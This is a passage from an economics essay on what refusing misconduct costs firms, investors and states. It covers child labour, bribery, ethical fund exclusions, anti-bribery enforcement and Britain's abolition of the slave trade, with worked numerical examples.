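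Even partners who watch each other closely may be tempted to cheat in their last dealings. The agent in the example above would lose income worth 300 by stealing if his career were endless. If he means to retire in four years, that income is worth only about 95, so stealing the 100 pays even if every merchant hears of it. With five years left, it is worth about 114, and he does better to stay honest. Parents who want to pass on a good name and firms that expect to outlive their managers have longer horizons, which gives them more reason to be honest near the end of a career.

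In all these cases the most dangerous competitor is the careful exploiter. It builds up the same good record as an honest agent, so records of past conduct can at best remove its growth advantage, not reverse it. Scrupulous agents can outgrow it only if partners can tell *why* it behaves well, as Gauthier and Frank hoped, or if it misjudges what it can get away with, as many of the firms caught falsifying their accounts presumably did. Otherwise it keeps whatever growth it gains from untraced thefts, and the scrupulous agent's share keeps shrinking.

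## What have firms and investors paid for refusing?

A firm whose customers can't see its scruples earns no trust for them, so it has to compete on price. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argues that price competition spreads misconduct even among business owners who dislike it. He assumes that owners want more ethical conduct the richer they are, as people do with most things they buy. When some firms cut their costs through misconduct, prices fall and their honest competitors earn less, so those competitors behave less ethically too.

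### Cheaper shoes and smaller tariffs

Shleifer's first example is child labour. Suppose a workshop owner makes 10,000 pairs of shoes a year. Each pair costs her 8 to make with adult workers and would cost 7 with children. As her competitors start to employ children, the price of shoes falls.

| Price of a pair | Her yearly income with adult workers | Her yearly income with child workers |
|---|---|---|
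| 10 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| 9 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 8 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 7.50 | −5,000 | 5,000 |

Refusing to employ children costs the workshop's owner 10,000 a year, whatever shoes sell for. That is a third of what she could earn by employing them when shoes sell for 10, half at 9, and all of it at 8. While the price is above 8, she can live more modestly and keep the workshop at full size, so her market share need not shrink. Below 8, she loses money on every pair and has to close or employ children. Families face similar pressure, since parents who send their children to work can outspend parents who don't.

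Shleifer also distinguishes two kinds of corruption. In corruption with theft, an official takes a bribe and lets a firm underpay the state. An importer who owes a tariff of 20 might pay the customs officer 5 instead. In corruption without theft, the official demands extra money for something the firm is already entitled to. A permit with an official fee of 20 might cost the firm 25.

Corruption with theft lowers the briber's costs, so competition spreads it. The honest importer pays 15 more per crate than the bribing one, before counting any penalty the briber might face under laws against bribery, and neither the briber nor the officer has a reason to report the deal. Corruption without theft raises the payer's costs and gives the payer a reason to complain. Shleifer thinks it is common anyway, partly because senior officials in some countries sell posts to the highest bidder and honest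 candidates can't afford them. A firm that refuses to pay and waits a year for its permit may still lose its customers to competitors who paid the extra 5.

Misleading accounts can affect growth more directly, by making capital cheaper. During the technology bubble around 2000, companies that reported inflated earnings could issue shares at a high price and use them to buy other companies. Suppose two firms are each really worth 100, but misleading accounts have raised one firm's market value to 150. It buys the honest firm by issuing new shares with a market value of 100. The honest firm's owners then hold 100/250, or 40 per cent, of a company really worth 200, so their stake is worth 80. They have suffered a one-off loss of a fifth. But the honest managers have also lost control of their firm, and the new owners have no reason to keep its accounting standards.

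Shleifer doubts that markets will correct such abuses, though some economists expect them to eventually, once buyers turn against child labour or investors discover that the earnings were false. He argues that most people want cheap shoes and don't care who makes them, and that a subcontractor who waits for public opinion to change will go bankrupt first. Protests and boycotts work better on a firm like Nike, which earns extra from its name and can afford to give in, than on a subcontractor with no margin.

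He is still optimistic about the long run, because competition also makes societies richer. Richer people pay more for ethical conduct, both as customers and through governments that can enforce their laws, and he thinks their ideas of right and wrong become less tribal. This is a reason to expect less child labour in rich countries, but much less reason to think that a scrupulous firm can keep up with an unscrupulous one in the meantime. A shoemaker may have to close decades before her customers are willing to pay more.

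### Does fiercer competition make owners less ethical?

Dewatripont and Tirole (2022), in *The Morality of Markets*, reached the more reassuring conclusion that, under certain conditions, the intensity of competition has no effect on how ethically a firm behaves. In their model, each firm chooses a price and a level of ethics, and its owner cares about profit and, to some degree, about the good or harm the industry does.

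Suppose a factory can filter its waste for 1 per unit of output, which prevents harm worth 3 per unit to the neighbours. An owner who gives the neighbours' losses half the weight of her own values the filter at 1.5 and installs it. If she sells 100,000 units, she pays 100,000 for something she values at 150,000. If new competitors reduce her sales to 1,000 units, she pays 1,000 for something she values at 1,500. The number of units cancels out, so she makes the same choice. In general, the owner chooses the level of ethics $a$ at which

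$$\alpha\,W'(a) = c'(a) + \varphi'(a).$$

Here $W'$ is the benefit to society, per unit sold, of behaving slightly more ethically, and $\alpha$ is the weight the owner gives to that benefit. The extra production cost is $c'$, and $\varphi'$ is the price cut that would keep customers from leaving (negative if customers like the more ethical product). The equation does not include the number of competitors or the demand for the firm's product.

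The result holds even if customers want misconduct, as when patients ask a doctor for opioids they don't need. Fiercer competition increases the number of patients a doctor can attract by giving in, but it also lowers his fees, so each patient is worth less to him. When prices can move freely, these two effects cancel exactly.

Dewatripont and Tirole disagree with Shleifer mainly because they keep $\alpha$ fixed, while he assumes that owners care less about ethics as they get poorer. Which assumption is better depends on who owns the firm. A shoemaker who can barely feed her family probably fits Shleifer's account. A wealthy shareholder with stakes in hundreds of companies will hardly notice if one of them earns less, so a fixed $\alpha$ seems reasonable in that case.

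The equation also requires that the cost of ethics be proportional to output and that owners mind harm in proportion to its amount. A scruple doesn't meet this last condition, since someone with a scruple against lying minds the lie itself, however many sales it brings in. Dewatripont and Tirole consider such owners as well. Suppose an owner would give up at most 10,000 a year to avoid lying to customers, and honesty costs her 1 on every sale. She stays honest as long as she sells fewer than 10,000 units a year. If she starts at 5,000 and her sales grow by 5 per cent a year, she reaches that point after about 14 years. Competition that divides the market among more firms therefore helps keep her honest by keeping her sales down. An owner who wouldn't lie for any amount of money never reaches such a point, but she forgoes more money as her business grows.

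Another result in the same paper is closer to the case of a scrupulous firm with an unconstrained rival. This one applies when owners differ in how much they care about ethics and no firm can run at a loss. As competition becomes extremely intense, every firm ends up behaving like the least ethical of the profit-seeking firms.

The factory's filter shows why. Suppose it costs 1 per unit, customers will pay 0.5 more for a clean product, and workers and investors will each accept 0.2 less to be associated with it. That leaves 0.1 for the owner to pay. An owner who cares can pay it out of her profit until competition from an unfiltered factory removes that profit. If customers were willing to pay 0.6, even a rival who cared only about profit would install the filter. The fiercest competition therefore leaves only the ethical practices that customers, workers and investors fully pay for. Dewatripont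 and Tirole cite research that fits this pattern, in which non-profit hospitals gave more weight to financial income when they faced more competition from profit-seeking ones.

Neither model includes growth over time, so the honest firm's loss in either could be one-off or compounding.

### Garages, bribes and buyers

Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel studied private garages that test vehicle emissions in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Drivers want their cars to pass, but a garage breaks the law if it passes a car that should fail. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a higher share of cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Where the authorities restrict the fee, a strict garage can't compensate by charging less. Dewatripont and Tirole also expect competition to make firms less ethical in that situation.

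The study measures pass rates and lost customers, but a yearly loss of customers need not compound. Suppose a garage has 1,000 customers. Each year a tenth of them move away or sell their cars and 100 new ones arrive, so the total is steady. If strictness makes another 1 per cent leave each year, the garage shrinks only until departures again equal arrivals, at about 909 customers. That is a one-off loss of 9 per cent, spread over some years. But if new customers come on the recommendation of old ones, a smaller garage also gains fewer, so the extra 1 per cent a year keeps its growth rate lower and the loss compounds. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to follow strict and lenient garages long enough to see whether the strict ones level off.

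In *Are Corruption and Taxation Really Harmful to Growth?* (2007), Raymond Fisman and Jakob Svensson used a survey of firms in Uganda and found that higher bribe payments were associated with slower growth, and that bribes hurt growth more than taxes did. A simple comparison of firms would have been misleading because officials may demand more from firms that are doing well, so Fisman and Svensson relied on the average bribe rate among firms in the same industry and place.

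The study is good evidence that widespread bribery is a burden on business, but fairly weak evidence about how much faster or slower a firm grows if it refuses to pay while its neighbours do. It compares places and industries where officials take a lot with those where they take little. Suppose firms grow by 6 per cent a year in a town where officials take little and by 3 per cent in a town where they take a lot. A firm in the second town that refuses to pay might grow by 4 per cent, because it keeps the money, or by 1 per cent, because the officials cut off its electricity. The town's average would be 3 per cent in both cases, so comparing averages can't show which happened.

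In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015), Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao set up laboratory markets in which sellers could offer a cheap product that took money from an uninvolved third person, or a more expensive one that did less harm or none. In Switzerland, many buyers kept paying extra for the less harmful product, and more competition among sellers didn't generally stop them. Harmful production was more common in the Chinese markets, although outside the market setting, Chinese participants showed just as much concern for others.

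Buyers pay the premium on each sale, so it affects the level of a seller's income. It can also limit how large a scrupulous seller becomes. If 40 per cent of buyers will pay 1.20 extra for a harmless product that costs 1 more to make, the scrupulous seller earns more per sale than its rival but can't sell profitably to the other 60 per cent, so it ends up with at most 40 per cent of the market. It can keep that share as long as the buyers don't change their minds. Buyers in the experiment were also told what they were choosing, whereas someone buying shoes in a shop usually doesn't know who made them.

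### Investors who won't own certain shares

An investor's loss is easier to interpret because it is measured as a difference in yearly return. If the investor reinvests everything, that difference is also the difference in growth rate, so investment returns give the cleanest measurements of what refusing costs.

There is a simple argument that refusing to own some companies must lower returns. Suppose a tobacco company will pay its shareholders 10 a year forever. If investors want 8 per cent a year, they will pay 125 for it. If many refuse to own it and the price falls to 100, whoever buys it at that price earns 10 per cent. An investor who refuses, and would otherwise have kept 5 per cent of her money in such companies, loses 2 percentage points a year on that 5 per cent, or 0.1 points on her whole portfolio. After 50 years she has about 5 per cent less than an investor who owned them.

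The cost of refusing also rises with the number of investors who refuse, which makes it frequency-dependent. A lone refuser doesn't move the share price and so gives up no premium. As more investors refuse, tobacco shares become cheaper and the people who still buy them earn more, though the supply of cheap shares limits how much they can invest at the higher return.

In *The Price of Sin* (2009), Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk studied American companies that make alcohol or tobacco or run gambling businesses. They found that institutions under public scrutiny, such as pension funds, held fewer of these "sin" stocks than of comparable ones, and that the stocks earned higher returns. If that premium is permanent, investors who avoid these stocks bear a compounding cost.

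David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi later argued in *Sin Stocks Revisited* (2017) that the sin premium disappears after accounting for two ordinary company traits, high profitability and cautious investment. Companies with these traits tend to do well whatever they sell. If that is right, a scrupulous investor can earn the same premium from a profitable, cautious soap maker, and refusing to own tobacco costs almost nothing. $G$ in the growth gap would then be close to zero.

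Past returns can also mislead because attitudes change. When investors start to shun the tobacco company and its share price falls from 125 to 100, existing shareholders lose a fifth of their shares' value. A study of those years would find that sin stocks did badly, even though people who buy at 100 can expect to do well. If disapproval later fades and the price recovers, the shares do better than either group had reason to expect.

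### The Norwegian fund

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, which invests the country's oil and gas income abroad, has for many years published how its ethical exclusions affect returns. It has excluded some companies for their products, such as certain weapons, tobacco and coal, and others for their conduct, including serious human rights violations and severe environmental damage. According to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment 2025*, the fund's index of shares has returned 2.42 percentage points less since 2006 than it would have without any exclusions, or 0.03 points a year.

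The yearly figure is smaller than 2.42 divided by 20 years, which is 0.12, because the 2.42 points are a percentage of the money invested at the start, and the index has grown a great deal since then. If 100 would have become 400 without exclusions, it became about 397.6 with them. That is 0.6 per cent less, or 0.03 per cent a year over 20 years.

The fund gives separate figures for products and conduct. The last two columns of the table project its yearly figures forward with the share formula, on the assumption that the effect stays constant and that an otherwise identical rival starts with the same amount.

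| Exclusions | Total effect since 2006 | Effect per year | Wealth after 50 years, compared with the rival's | Share after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For products | −3.51 points | −0.04 points | 2.0% lower | 40.1% |
| For conduct | +1.10 points | +0.01 points | 0.5% higher | 52.5% |
| All | −2.42 points | −0.03 points | 1.5% lower | 42.6% |

If the fund kept losing at this rate for 50 years, its shareholdings would be about 1.5 per cent smaller than they could have been (between 1.2 and 1.7 per cent, allowing for rounding in the yearly figure). Compared with a fund that started equal and excluded nothing, its portion of their combined holdings would fall from 50 to 49.6 per cent. This cost compounds, but so slowly that it would hardly matter in any contest lasting less than several centuries. Norway could offset it entirely by cutting its yearly spending by 0.03 per cent of the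 fund's value.

The exclusions may not have a lasting cost. In an earlier report, the fund put the loss between 2006 and 2017 at 1.6 percentage points, according to Arab News' *Norway’s $1 trillion wealth fund earned less money due to ethical considerations*. A shortfall grows with the market, so if share prices double, a shortfall of 1.6 becomes 3.2 even if the exclusions do no further damage. World share prices have risen by much more than half since 2017, yet the shortfall has grown only from 1.6 to 2.42. If the fund calculated both figures in the same way, its exclusions must have slightly raised returns in the later years. With a gap this small, twenty years is too short to tell a real cost from luck.

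The difference between product and conduct exclusions makes some sense. Norges Bank Investment Management attributes most of the loss from product exclusions to weapons manufacturers, which can be profitable and law-abiding. Companies that badly damage the environment may face lawsuits and clean-up costs, and excluding them was especially good for returns. The fund also sells shares in companies whose behaviour looks financially risky, which it estimates has added 0.01 points a year since 2012. These sales don't count as acting on scruples, since an investor with no ethics would sell the same shares if it expected them to do badly.

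The cost is low partly because an investor can buy shares in so many other companies. In 2017 the fund owned shares in about 9,100 companies and had excluded 73 on its ethics council's advice. A weapons company that stopped making weapons would lose far more than a shareholder who sold its shares and bought others. The Norwegian figures are therefore very weak evidence of what refusal costs the firms themselves.

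### Exclusions that threatened to become expensive

In November 2025, Norway's parliament voted 85 to 17 to stop the country's oil fund from excluding more companies on ethical grounds, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025). A few months earlier, the fund had sold its shares in Caterpillar, the American company whose bulldozers Israel used in the Palestinian territories, and the US government had publicly expressed concern. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, feared that the same rules would force the fund to sell Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet because of their work for the Israeli government, according to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (2025).

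The technology shares in question were worth up to 230 billion dollars, about 11 per cent of the fund, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025). Excluding them would lower the fund's annual return by about 0.55 points, some 18 times the average cost of its exclusions so far, if they did 5 points a year better than the rest of the market, and would raise it by as much if they did 5 points worse. A lead of that size couldn't last for centuries. Shares that start at 11 per cent of a portfolio and grow 5 points a year faster than the rest make up half of it after about 42 years, and nearly all of it within another century.

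It is unclear whether the fund would ever have had to sell its technology holdings. Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren’t at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025) reports that Cecilie Hellestveit, who resigned from the ethics council in protest, said they were never at risk. The government may also have cared more about American displeasure than about returns. A powerful state can punish those whose scruples it objects to, and the fund's calculations do not account for this.

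Under the temporary rules, Norway's central bank, which manages the fund, can reverse old exclusions but can't add new ones. The ethics council still passes on information about companies but no longer recommends excluding them. On 15 October 2026, a government committee proposed permanent rules that would let the fund invest in Western companies that make nuclear weapons, according to *Ny rapport om oljefond-etikk* (Wergeland and Lydersen, 2026). The proposals would also permanently end the council's right to recommend exclusions. The council's chair has said he will resign if the government accepts this, according to *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza* (ABC Color, 2026). As of late October, the government had not decided.

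These events are a reason to be careful with the figure of 0.03 points, which is the average cost of the exclusions Norway was willing to make. When the next ones looked likely to cost far more, parliament changed the rules, so the figure does not include them. An agent that refused whatever the cost might have paid much more. The committee's proposal on nuclear weapons would also reverse some of the exclusions in the group that has cost the fund most.

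### Firms that drop out of the data

Studies of firms have a related problem, because a survey can question only firms that still exist. Suppose 100 scrupulous and 100 unscrupulous firms start at the same size, which we can call 1. The unscrupulous ones grow faster, but scandals and prosecutions ruin more of them. (The rates are invented.)

| | Unscrupulous firms | Scrupulous firms |
|---|---|---|
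| Yearly growth of a surviving firm | 6% | 5% |
| Firms ruined each year | 3% | 1% |
| Firms left after 20 years | 54 | 82 |
| Average size of a surviving firm | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Combined size of the group | 174 | 217 |

The scrupulous group as a whole has grown about 1.1 percentage points a year faster than the unscrupulous group, because fewer of its members were ruined. A researcher who looks only at the survivors will conclude that scruples reduce growth by a percentage point a year. This survivorship bias makes misconduct look more profitable than it is, because it leaves out those who were ruined.

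The bias can also hide the cost of scruples. Suppose half of the 100 scrupulous firms work in trades where honesty costs nothing, and the other half in trades where competitors who pay bribes drive them out of business within ten years. The survivors grow as fast as other firms, so a survey of them would show no cost, even though scruples ruined half of the firms that had them. Shleifer's shoe subcontractors might be an example. If every subcontractor that refused to employ children has closed, no study of existing subcontractors can measure the cost of refusing.

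Researchers can avoid most of this by following every firm that existed at the start and counting the failures as losses. Share indices come fairly close, because they include a company's losses as it fails. Finding out why a firm closed is harder, since an owner who refused to pay bribes may leave the same bankruptcy papers as one who was bad at business. Firms also change their behaviour. If the shoemaker starts employing children to stay open, a later survey will count her business among the successful firms that employ children, and its readers won't know that she once refused.

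## Does legal enforcement remove the cost?

A shoemaker who won't employ children keeps her customers if no other workshop can employ children either. A law against child labour can bring this about by raising the expected punishment, $P$ in the growth gap, for any rival that breaks it. Once the expected punishment is as large as the rival's gain, refusing to employ children is no longer a disadvantage.

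A scruple can then be costly only if it asks for more than the law does, or if the state doesn't enforce the law. Bribery abroad is an example of both. British law bans "facilitation payments", which get an official to do what he already has to do, while American law allows them (Zeume 2016, *Bribes and Firm Value*). A British exporter who refuses to pay a clerk for stamping her permit is only obeying the law, as her British competitors must. An American exporter who refuses may wait longer for the stamp than an American rival who pays.

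### When breaking the law still pays

The economist Gary Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to do better by it than by using their time and money in other ways. In *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1968), the expected utility of an offence is

$$EU = p\,U(Y-f) + (1-p)\,U(Y),$$

where $Y$ is what the offence brings in, $p$ the chance of conviction, $f$ the punishment converted into money, and $U$ the value the offender puts on each outcome. For someone who cares only about the average amount of money, crime stops paying when $pf$ exceeds $Y$.

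Suppose a fraud brings in 10, the penalty is 25, and the state punishes one fraud in three. The average penalty per fraud is 8.33, so fraud still earns 1.67. To make it unprofitable, the state has to raise the chance of punishment above 40 per cent or the penalty above 30.

Raising the penalty looks cheaper than catching more offenders, because it takes no extra police. Becker suggests that this is why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals but punished them severely. However, juries may refuse to convict if they find the sentence too harsh, and a firm can't pay a fine larger than its assets.

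Becker doesn't expect a sensible state to stop every offence. He has it minimise the total loss to society,

$$L = D(O) + C(p,O) + bpfO.$$

Here $O$ is the number of offences, $D$ the net harm they do, and $C$ what it costs to catch and convict offenders. The formula's last term is the burden that punishment places on society, which is large for prison and close to zero for fines, since a fine only transfers money. If pushing the chance of punishment above 40 per cent would take 600 in extra police work and prevent only 500 of harm, the state does better to leave the fraud profitable. The calculation doesn't include the honest firm's competitive position.

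Becker also argues, more encouragingly, that at the margin crime earns less than honest work. Criminals seem to respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment, which in his model means that they like risk, and people who like risk will accept a lower average income for it. This may be true of burglars, but it is less likely to be true of companies, whose shareholders have little reason to accept lower returns in exchange for more risk.

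### One country goes first

Foreign bribery is a good test of enforcement because one country bound its own firms long before the others. The American Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 was the first law to ban bribing foreign officials, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *Influence Abroad* (2016). Most Western governments banned bribery at home but regarded it as necessary for doing business in some poorer countries. Christensen, Maffett and Rauter (2020), in *Policeman for the World*, borrow the term "discriminatory" for a regulation that binds only some of the firms that might pay bribes, and "uniform" for one that binds them all. A discriminatory regulation may do little to reduce bribery, because unregulated firms take over the business that regulated ones give up.

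Hines (1995) found in *Forbidden Payment* that American business activity fell sharply after 1977 in countries where bribery was common, as measured by four separate indicators. He concluded that the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act had weakened American firms' competitive position without making bribery much less important in international business. But Christensen and colleagues point out that other early studies found no statistically significant effect.

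The studies that found no effect fit the enforcement record better. *The Political Economy of the FCPA* (2017) counts only 52 enforcement actions by the end of 2000, or between two and three a year. With so few cases, bribery probably remained profitable for most American firms that were willing to risk it. Hines could still be right if managers overestimated the danger, or if the threat of prison deterred them despite the small chance of being caught. Many firms may also have obeyed the law because it was the law.

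Even a sharp fall in business could be a one-off cost. American firms might have withdrawn from the most corrupt markets within a few years and then grown as fast as their competitors.

### Binding the competitors

American companies had a strong interest in having foreign bribery banned for their competitors too, and they pressed their government to arrange it. In December 1997 the members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, signed a convention that required each of them to make foreign bribery a crime. In 1998 the United States also extended its own law to cover more foreign companies. A firm whose scruples put it at a disadvantage can therefore campaign for a law that binds its rivals, instead of simply bearing the cost or giving up its scruples.

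Signing a treaty did not guarantee enforcement, however. Zeume describes a letter in which an OECD working group complained that Britain had not brought a single foreign bribery case to court by June 2008. The United States did much of the early enforcement. Christensen and colleagues count 53 successful American prosecutions up to 2004, almost none against foreign firms. In the following fifteen years there were more than 300, over a third of them against foreign firms.

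After enforcement increased, investment from OECD countries in countries with a high risk of corruption fell by about 2.9 per cent, and American firms cut back no more than firms from other OECD countries. Foreign firms that American prosecutors could reach, because they had shares listed or a business in the United States, reduced their spending in risky countries by about 16 per cent more than firms the prosecutors could not reach. Some countries outside the OECD invested more, but not enough to replace what the others withdrew.

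This is fairly good evidence that enforcement can remove most of the disadvantage relative to rivals under the same law. Enforcement also burdens honest firms, which have to prove that they are honest. Companies subject to the American law spent about 43 days longer examining firms they wanted to buy in high-risk countries, a delay that competitors outside the law's reach can avoid.

### The British Bribery Act

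British governments tried several times in the early 2000s to pass a stricter bribery law. Lobbyists argued that it would only help foreign competitors, and the attempts failed. The Bribery Act 2010 made that argument harder to make, because it also covered foreign firms with operations in Britain.

Zeume studied how share prices moved over two days in March 2009, when the government put forward its draft of the Act. He compared 1,097 British firms according to how many of their subsidiaries were in countries with a reputation for corruption. Shares in a firm with six subsidiaries in Britain and one in Russia did about 0.7 per cent worse than shares in a firm with all seven in Britain, which was a typical difference in exposure. Foreign firms that competed directly with British ones, and had no British subsidiary that would bring them under the Act, did about 0.5 per cent better than other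 foreign firms. The competitors based outside the OECD gained almost twice as much.

After enforcement began in 2011, British firms' sales outside the OECD also grew 12 percentage points less than foreign firms' sales. In the 50 most corrupt countries, the difference was 28 points. In the published 2017 version of the paper, Zeume concludes that bribes make business easier in some countries, and that a law binding only some firms benefits the rest.

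Another explanation is that the Act made firms pay for new internal controls, even if they had never paid bribes. Zeume replies that foreign firms with a British subsidiary didn't have to introduce these controls, yet their shares also fell if they had business in corrupt countries. He also considers whether investors just expected more fines and legal bills. But those wouldn't reduce a subsidiary's sales, and sales fell behind even at subsidiaries that stayed open throughout. That is harder to explain without bribery, though cautious managers might have turned down legitimate contracts to avoid suspicion.

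The effect of the Act also differs somewhat from the cost of a scruple, because the 0.7 per cent loss is an average that includes British firms that had always refused to pay bribes. Those firms lost only the money they spent on controls, and they may have gained customers from British competitors that now had to stop. Firms that gave up bribery therefore probably lost more than 0.7 per cent.

### What a share price can't show

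A share price is a single value for all the profits investors expect a firm to make in the near and distant future, so a one-off cost and a compounding one can cause the same fall.

Suppose a share will pay a dividend of 5 next year, dividends grow by 3 per cent a year with the firm, and investors want a return of 8 per cent. In the standard formula, the price is next year's dividend divided by the difference between the required return and the growth rate:

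$$\frac{5}{0.08-0.03} = 100.$$

A new law then lowers the price to 99.3. Investors may expect every future dividend to be 0.7 per cent smaller, with the same growth rate. Or they may expect next year's dividend to be unchanged and growth to slow from 3 per cent to about 2.965 per cent.

| What investors expect | Price of the share | Firm's share after 1,000 years, against an equal rival |
|---|---|---|
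| No change | 100 | 50% |
| All dividends 0.7 per cent smaller | 99.3 | 49.8% |
| Growth slower by 0.035 points a year | 99.3 | 41.5% |

The share price also depends on the return investors want. Kim, Rees and Sila (2020), in *Do Anti-Bribery Laws Reduce the Cost of Equity?*, found that after the Act this return fell for British firms with a high exposure to bribery, and their internal controls improved. If it fell from 8 to 7.9 per cent in the example, the price would rise to about 102. A 2.7 per cent drop in expected dividends would then leave the share worth 99.3. So a small fall in price may reflect a larger loss of business, partly offset by cheaper capital.

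Sales figures are more informative, but as with the strict garages, they have to cover enough years to show whether the losses level off. Zeume's figures stop in 2012, soon after enforcement began, and the 12-point gap is the total difference in sales growth since before the Act, not a yearly one.

### The American pause of 2025

On 10 February 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to open no new foreign bribery cases for 180 days, unless the Attorney General made an exception. In the order, *Pausing Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement* (2025), he argued that prosecuting American businesses for "routine business practices in other nations" harmed the country's competitiveness and therefore its security. British lobbyists had made much the same argument against a stricter law twenty years earlier.

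The pause effectively ended on 9 June 2025, when the U.S. Department of Justice issued its *Guidelines for Investigations and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA)*. As Mondaq's *A Guide For Foreign Companies After FCPA Pause* explains, the Act hasn't changed, but prosecutors are to concentrate on cases such as bribery that helps drug cartels, threatens national security, or involves large and carefully hidden payments. They should also consider whether the bribery has injured an identifiable American company.

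Officials say they will pursue harmful bribery whatever the briber's nationality, but an honest American firm that loses a contract to a bribing competitor now has a better chance of seeing that competitor prosecuted than an honest German firm does. For the German firm, the cost of refusing to pay bribes may have risen, unless its own government or another one acts instead.

Enforcement has continued on a smaller scale. In the second half of 2025 the department settled with two companies, indicted a third and won two trials against individuals, according to the winter issue of Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026). McBride reports in *The State Of FCPA Enforcement* that by July 2026 the department's website listed only one corporate case for that year. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which brings civil cases, started none in 2025 or the first half of 2026. Nephew (2026),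 in *A Year Later*, judged that the pause and staff cuts had weakened American enforcement.

Enforcement has also increased in some areas. On 16 November 2026 the department announced its first case under a newer law against foreign officials who demand bribes, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026). Foley Hoag's *Anticorruption Enforcement And The FCPA* (2026) describes how other countries have been filling some of the gaps left by American policy. The European Union has adopted a new anti-corruption directive, and Britain's Serious Fraud Office has reached its first settlement of this type in several years, according to Mondaq's summer issue.

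The only corporate case McBride found for 2026 shows how hard it is to meet Becker's condition. Between 2013 and 2019, customs brokers working for the American company Scoular paid Mexican officials more than $400,000 to overlook problems with its shipments. This helped the company avoid more than $6.5 million in fees and costs. In July 2026, it agreed to pay a penalty of just over $10 million.

On these figures Scoular gained about 6.1 million, so a penalty of 10 million would deter such bribery only if the chance of punishment were above about 61 per cent. The delay makes deterrence weaker still. If the company earned 7 per cent a year on the money, its gain had grown to about 12 million by the time it settled, which is more than the penalty. (This leaves out legal fees, damage to its reputation and three years of reporting to the government.)

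Companies that report their own crimes can receive lighter penalties. The French medical device company Balt told the department about bribes it had paid to a doctor at a state hospital. In March 2026 the department declined to prosecute the company, though prosecutors charged two individuals. Balt had to give up 1.2 million dollars in gains. A penalty equal to the gain deters a profit-seeking firm only if the firm is certain to pay it. The policy still makes sense because it gives firms a reason to reveal crimes that might otherwise stay hidden.

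Bribery may well pay on average even when enforcement is stricter. Kim and colleagues cite an estimate by Karpoff and others that projects involving bribes remained profitable after the expected penalties and loss of reputation. If so, a firm that refuses to pay bribes gives up some profit even when enforcement is strict, and more when it is lax.

### Where the law does not reach

Shleifer doubts that regulation can achieve much against practices that cut costs, especially where the state has little power to enforce its rules. A weak state's penalties also deter less as crime rises, because its courts can convict only so many people. Suppose they can convict at most 50 people a year for a fraud that brings in 10 and carries a penalty of 25. If there are 100 frauds a year, half are punished and fraud is unprofitable. If a crisis raises the number to 200, only a quarter are punished, so fraud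 becomes profitable and more people take it up. The switch happens at 125 frauds, where the expected penalty equals the gain. Two countries with the same laws and courts can therefore end up with very different amounts of crime, and the same scruple may be costly in only one of them.

A rival may also change the law instead of breaking it. Suppose it takes a million dollars of lobbying to legalise a practice that would raise a firm's annual profit by 0.1 per cent of its revenue. The lobbying pays for itself within a year if the firm's revenue is above a billion dollars. Zeume cites survey evidence that large firms lobby while small firms bribe. Enforcement may therefore restrain an unscrupulous firm while it is small but fail once it has grown, which is when its competitors need protection most. Honest firms can lobby too, as the American exporters did before 1997, but they can't bribe legislators.

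Secret acts are hard to deter with any realistic penalty. If the chance of discovery is 1 per cent, a theft that brings in 10 needs a penalty above 1,000, and a thief who owns only 500 can't pay that. A manager can also go to prison for a theft the firm could never repay, but only if someone discovers it. *The OECD Anti Bribery Convention Changing the Currents of Trade* (2024) notes that bribes may be easier to hide in sales of specialised goods, such as infrastructure and defence projects, because these goods have no standard price for comparison.

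No international court can force a powerful government to obey. The United States could punish foreign companies because they wanted access to its markets, and even then it brought cases almost entirely against firms from countries that had ratified the OECD convention. A government that breaks a treaty or seizes territory faces only the penalties other governments choose to impose. If the seizure is worth 10 to the aggressor and its neighbours could together do 25 of damage, they must be more than 40 per cent likely to act to deter it. Each neighbour would rather leave the fighting to the others, so the real chance may be much lower.

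## What happened to states and movements that held back?

A few governments and peoples have held back even though no court could force them to. Britain dominated the Atlantic slave trade when it left in 1807, and it was still the world's leading naval power sixty years later. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, had renounced killing centuries before invaders took their islands in 1835. Protest movements that refuse to use violence often face governments that use it freely, yet in the best-known study they succeeded twice as often as armed rebels.

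### What Britain gave up

Around 1805, British ships carried about half of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic, and British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free the slaves in Britain's West Indian colonies. Until 1867, Britain also bribed, persuaded and sometimes forced other countries to stop trading in slaves.

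*Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) estimates that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost 1.78 per cent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867. By comparison, rich countries' foreign aid without commercial strings averaged 0.23 per cent of their national product between 1975 and 1996. About 5,000 British people also died in the campaign, mostly of disease.

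| Source of loss | Share of national income, yearly average |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55% |
| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23% |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval, diplomatic and legal work against the trade | 0.05% |

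(These lines add up to 1.95, not 1.78. The difference equals the line for West African exports, so the total may leave that line out to avoid counting the same trade twice.)

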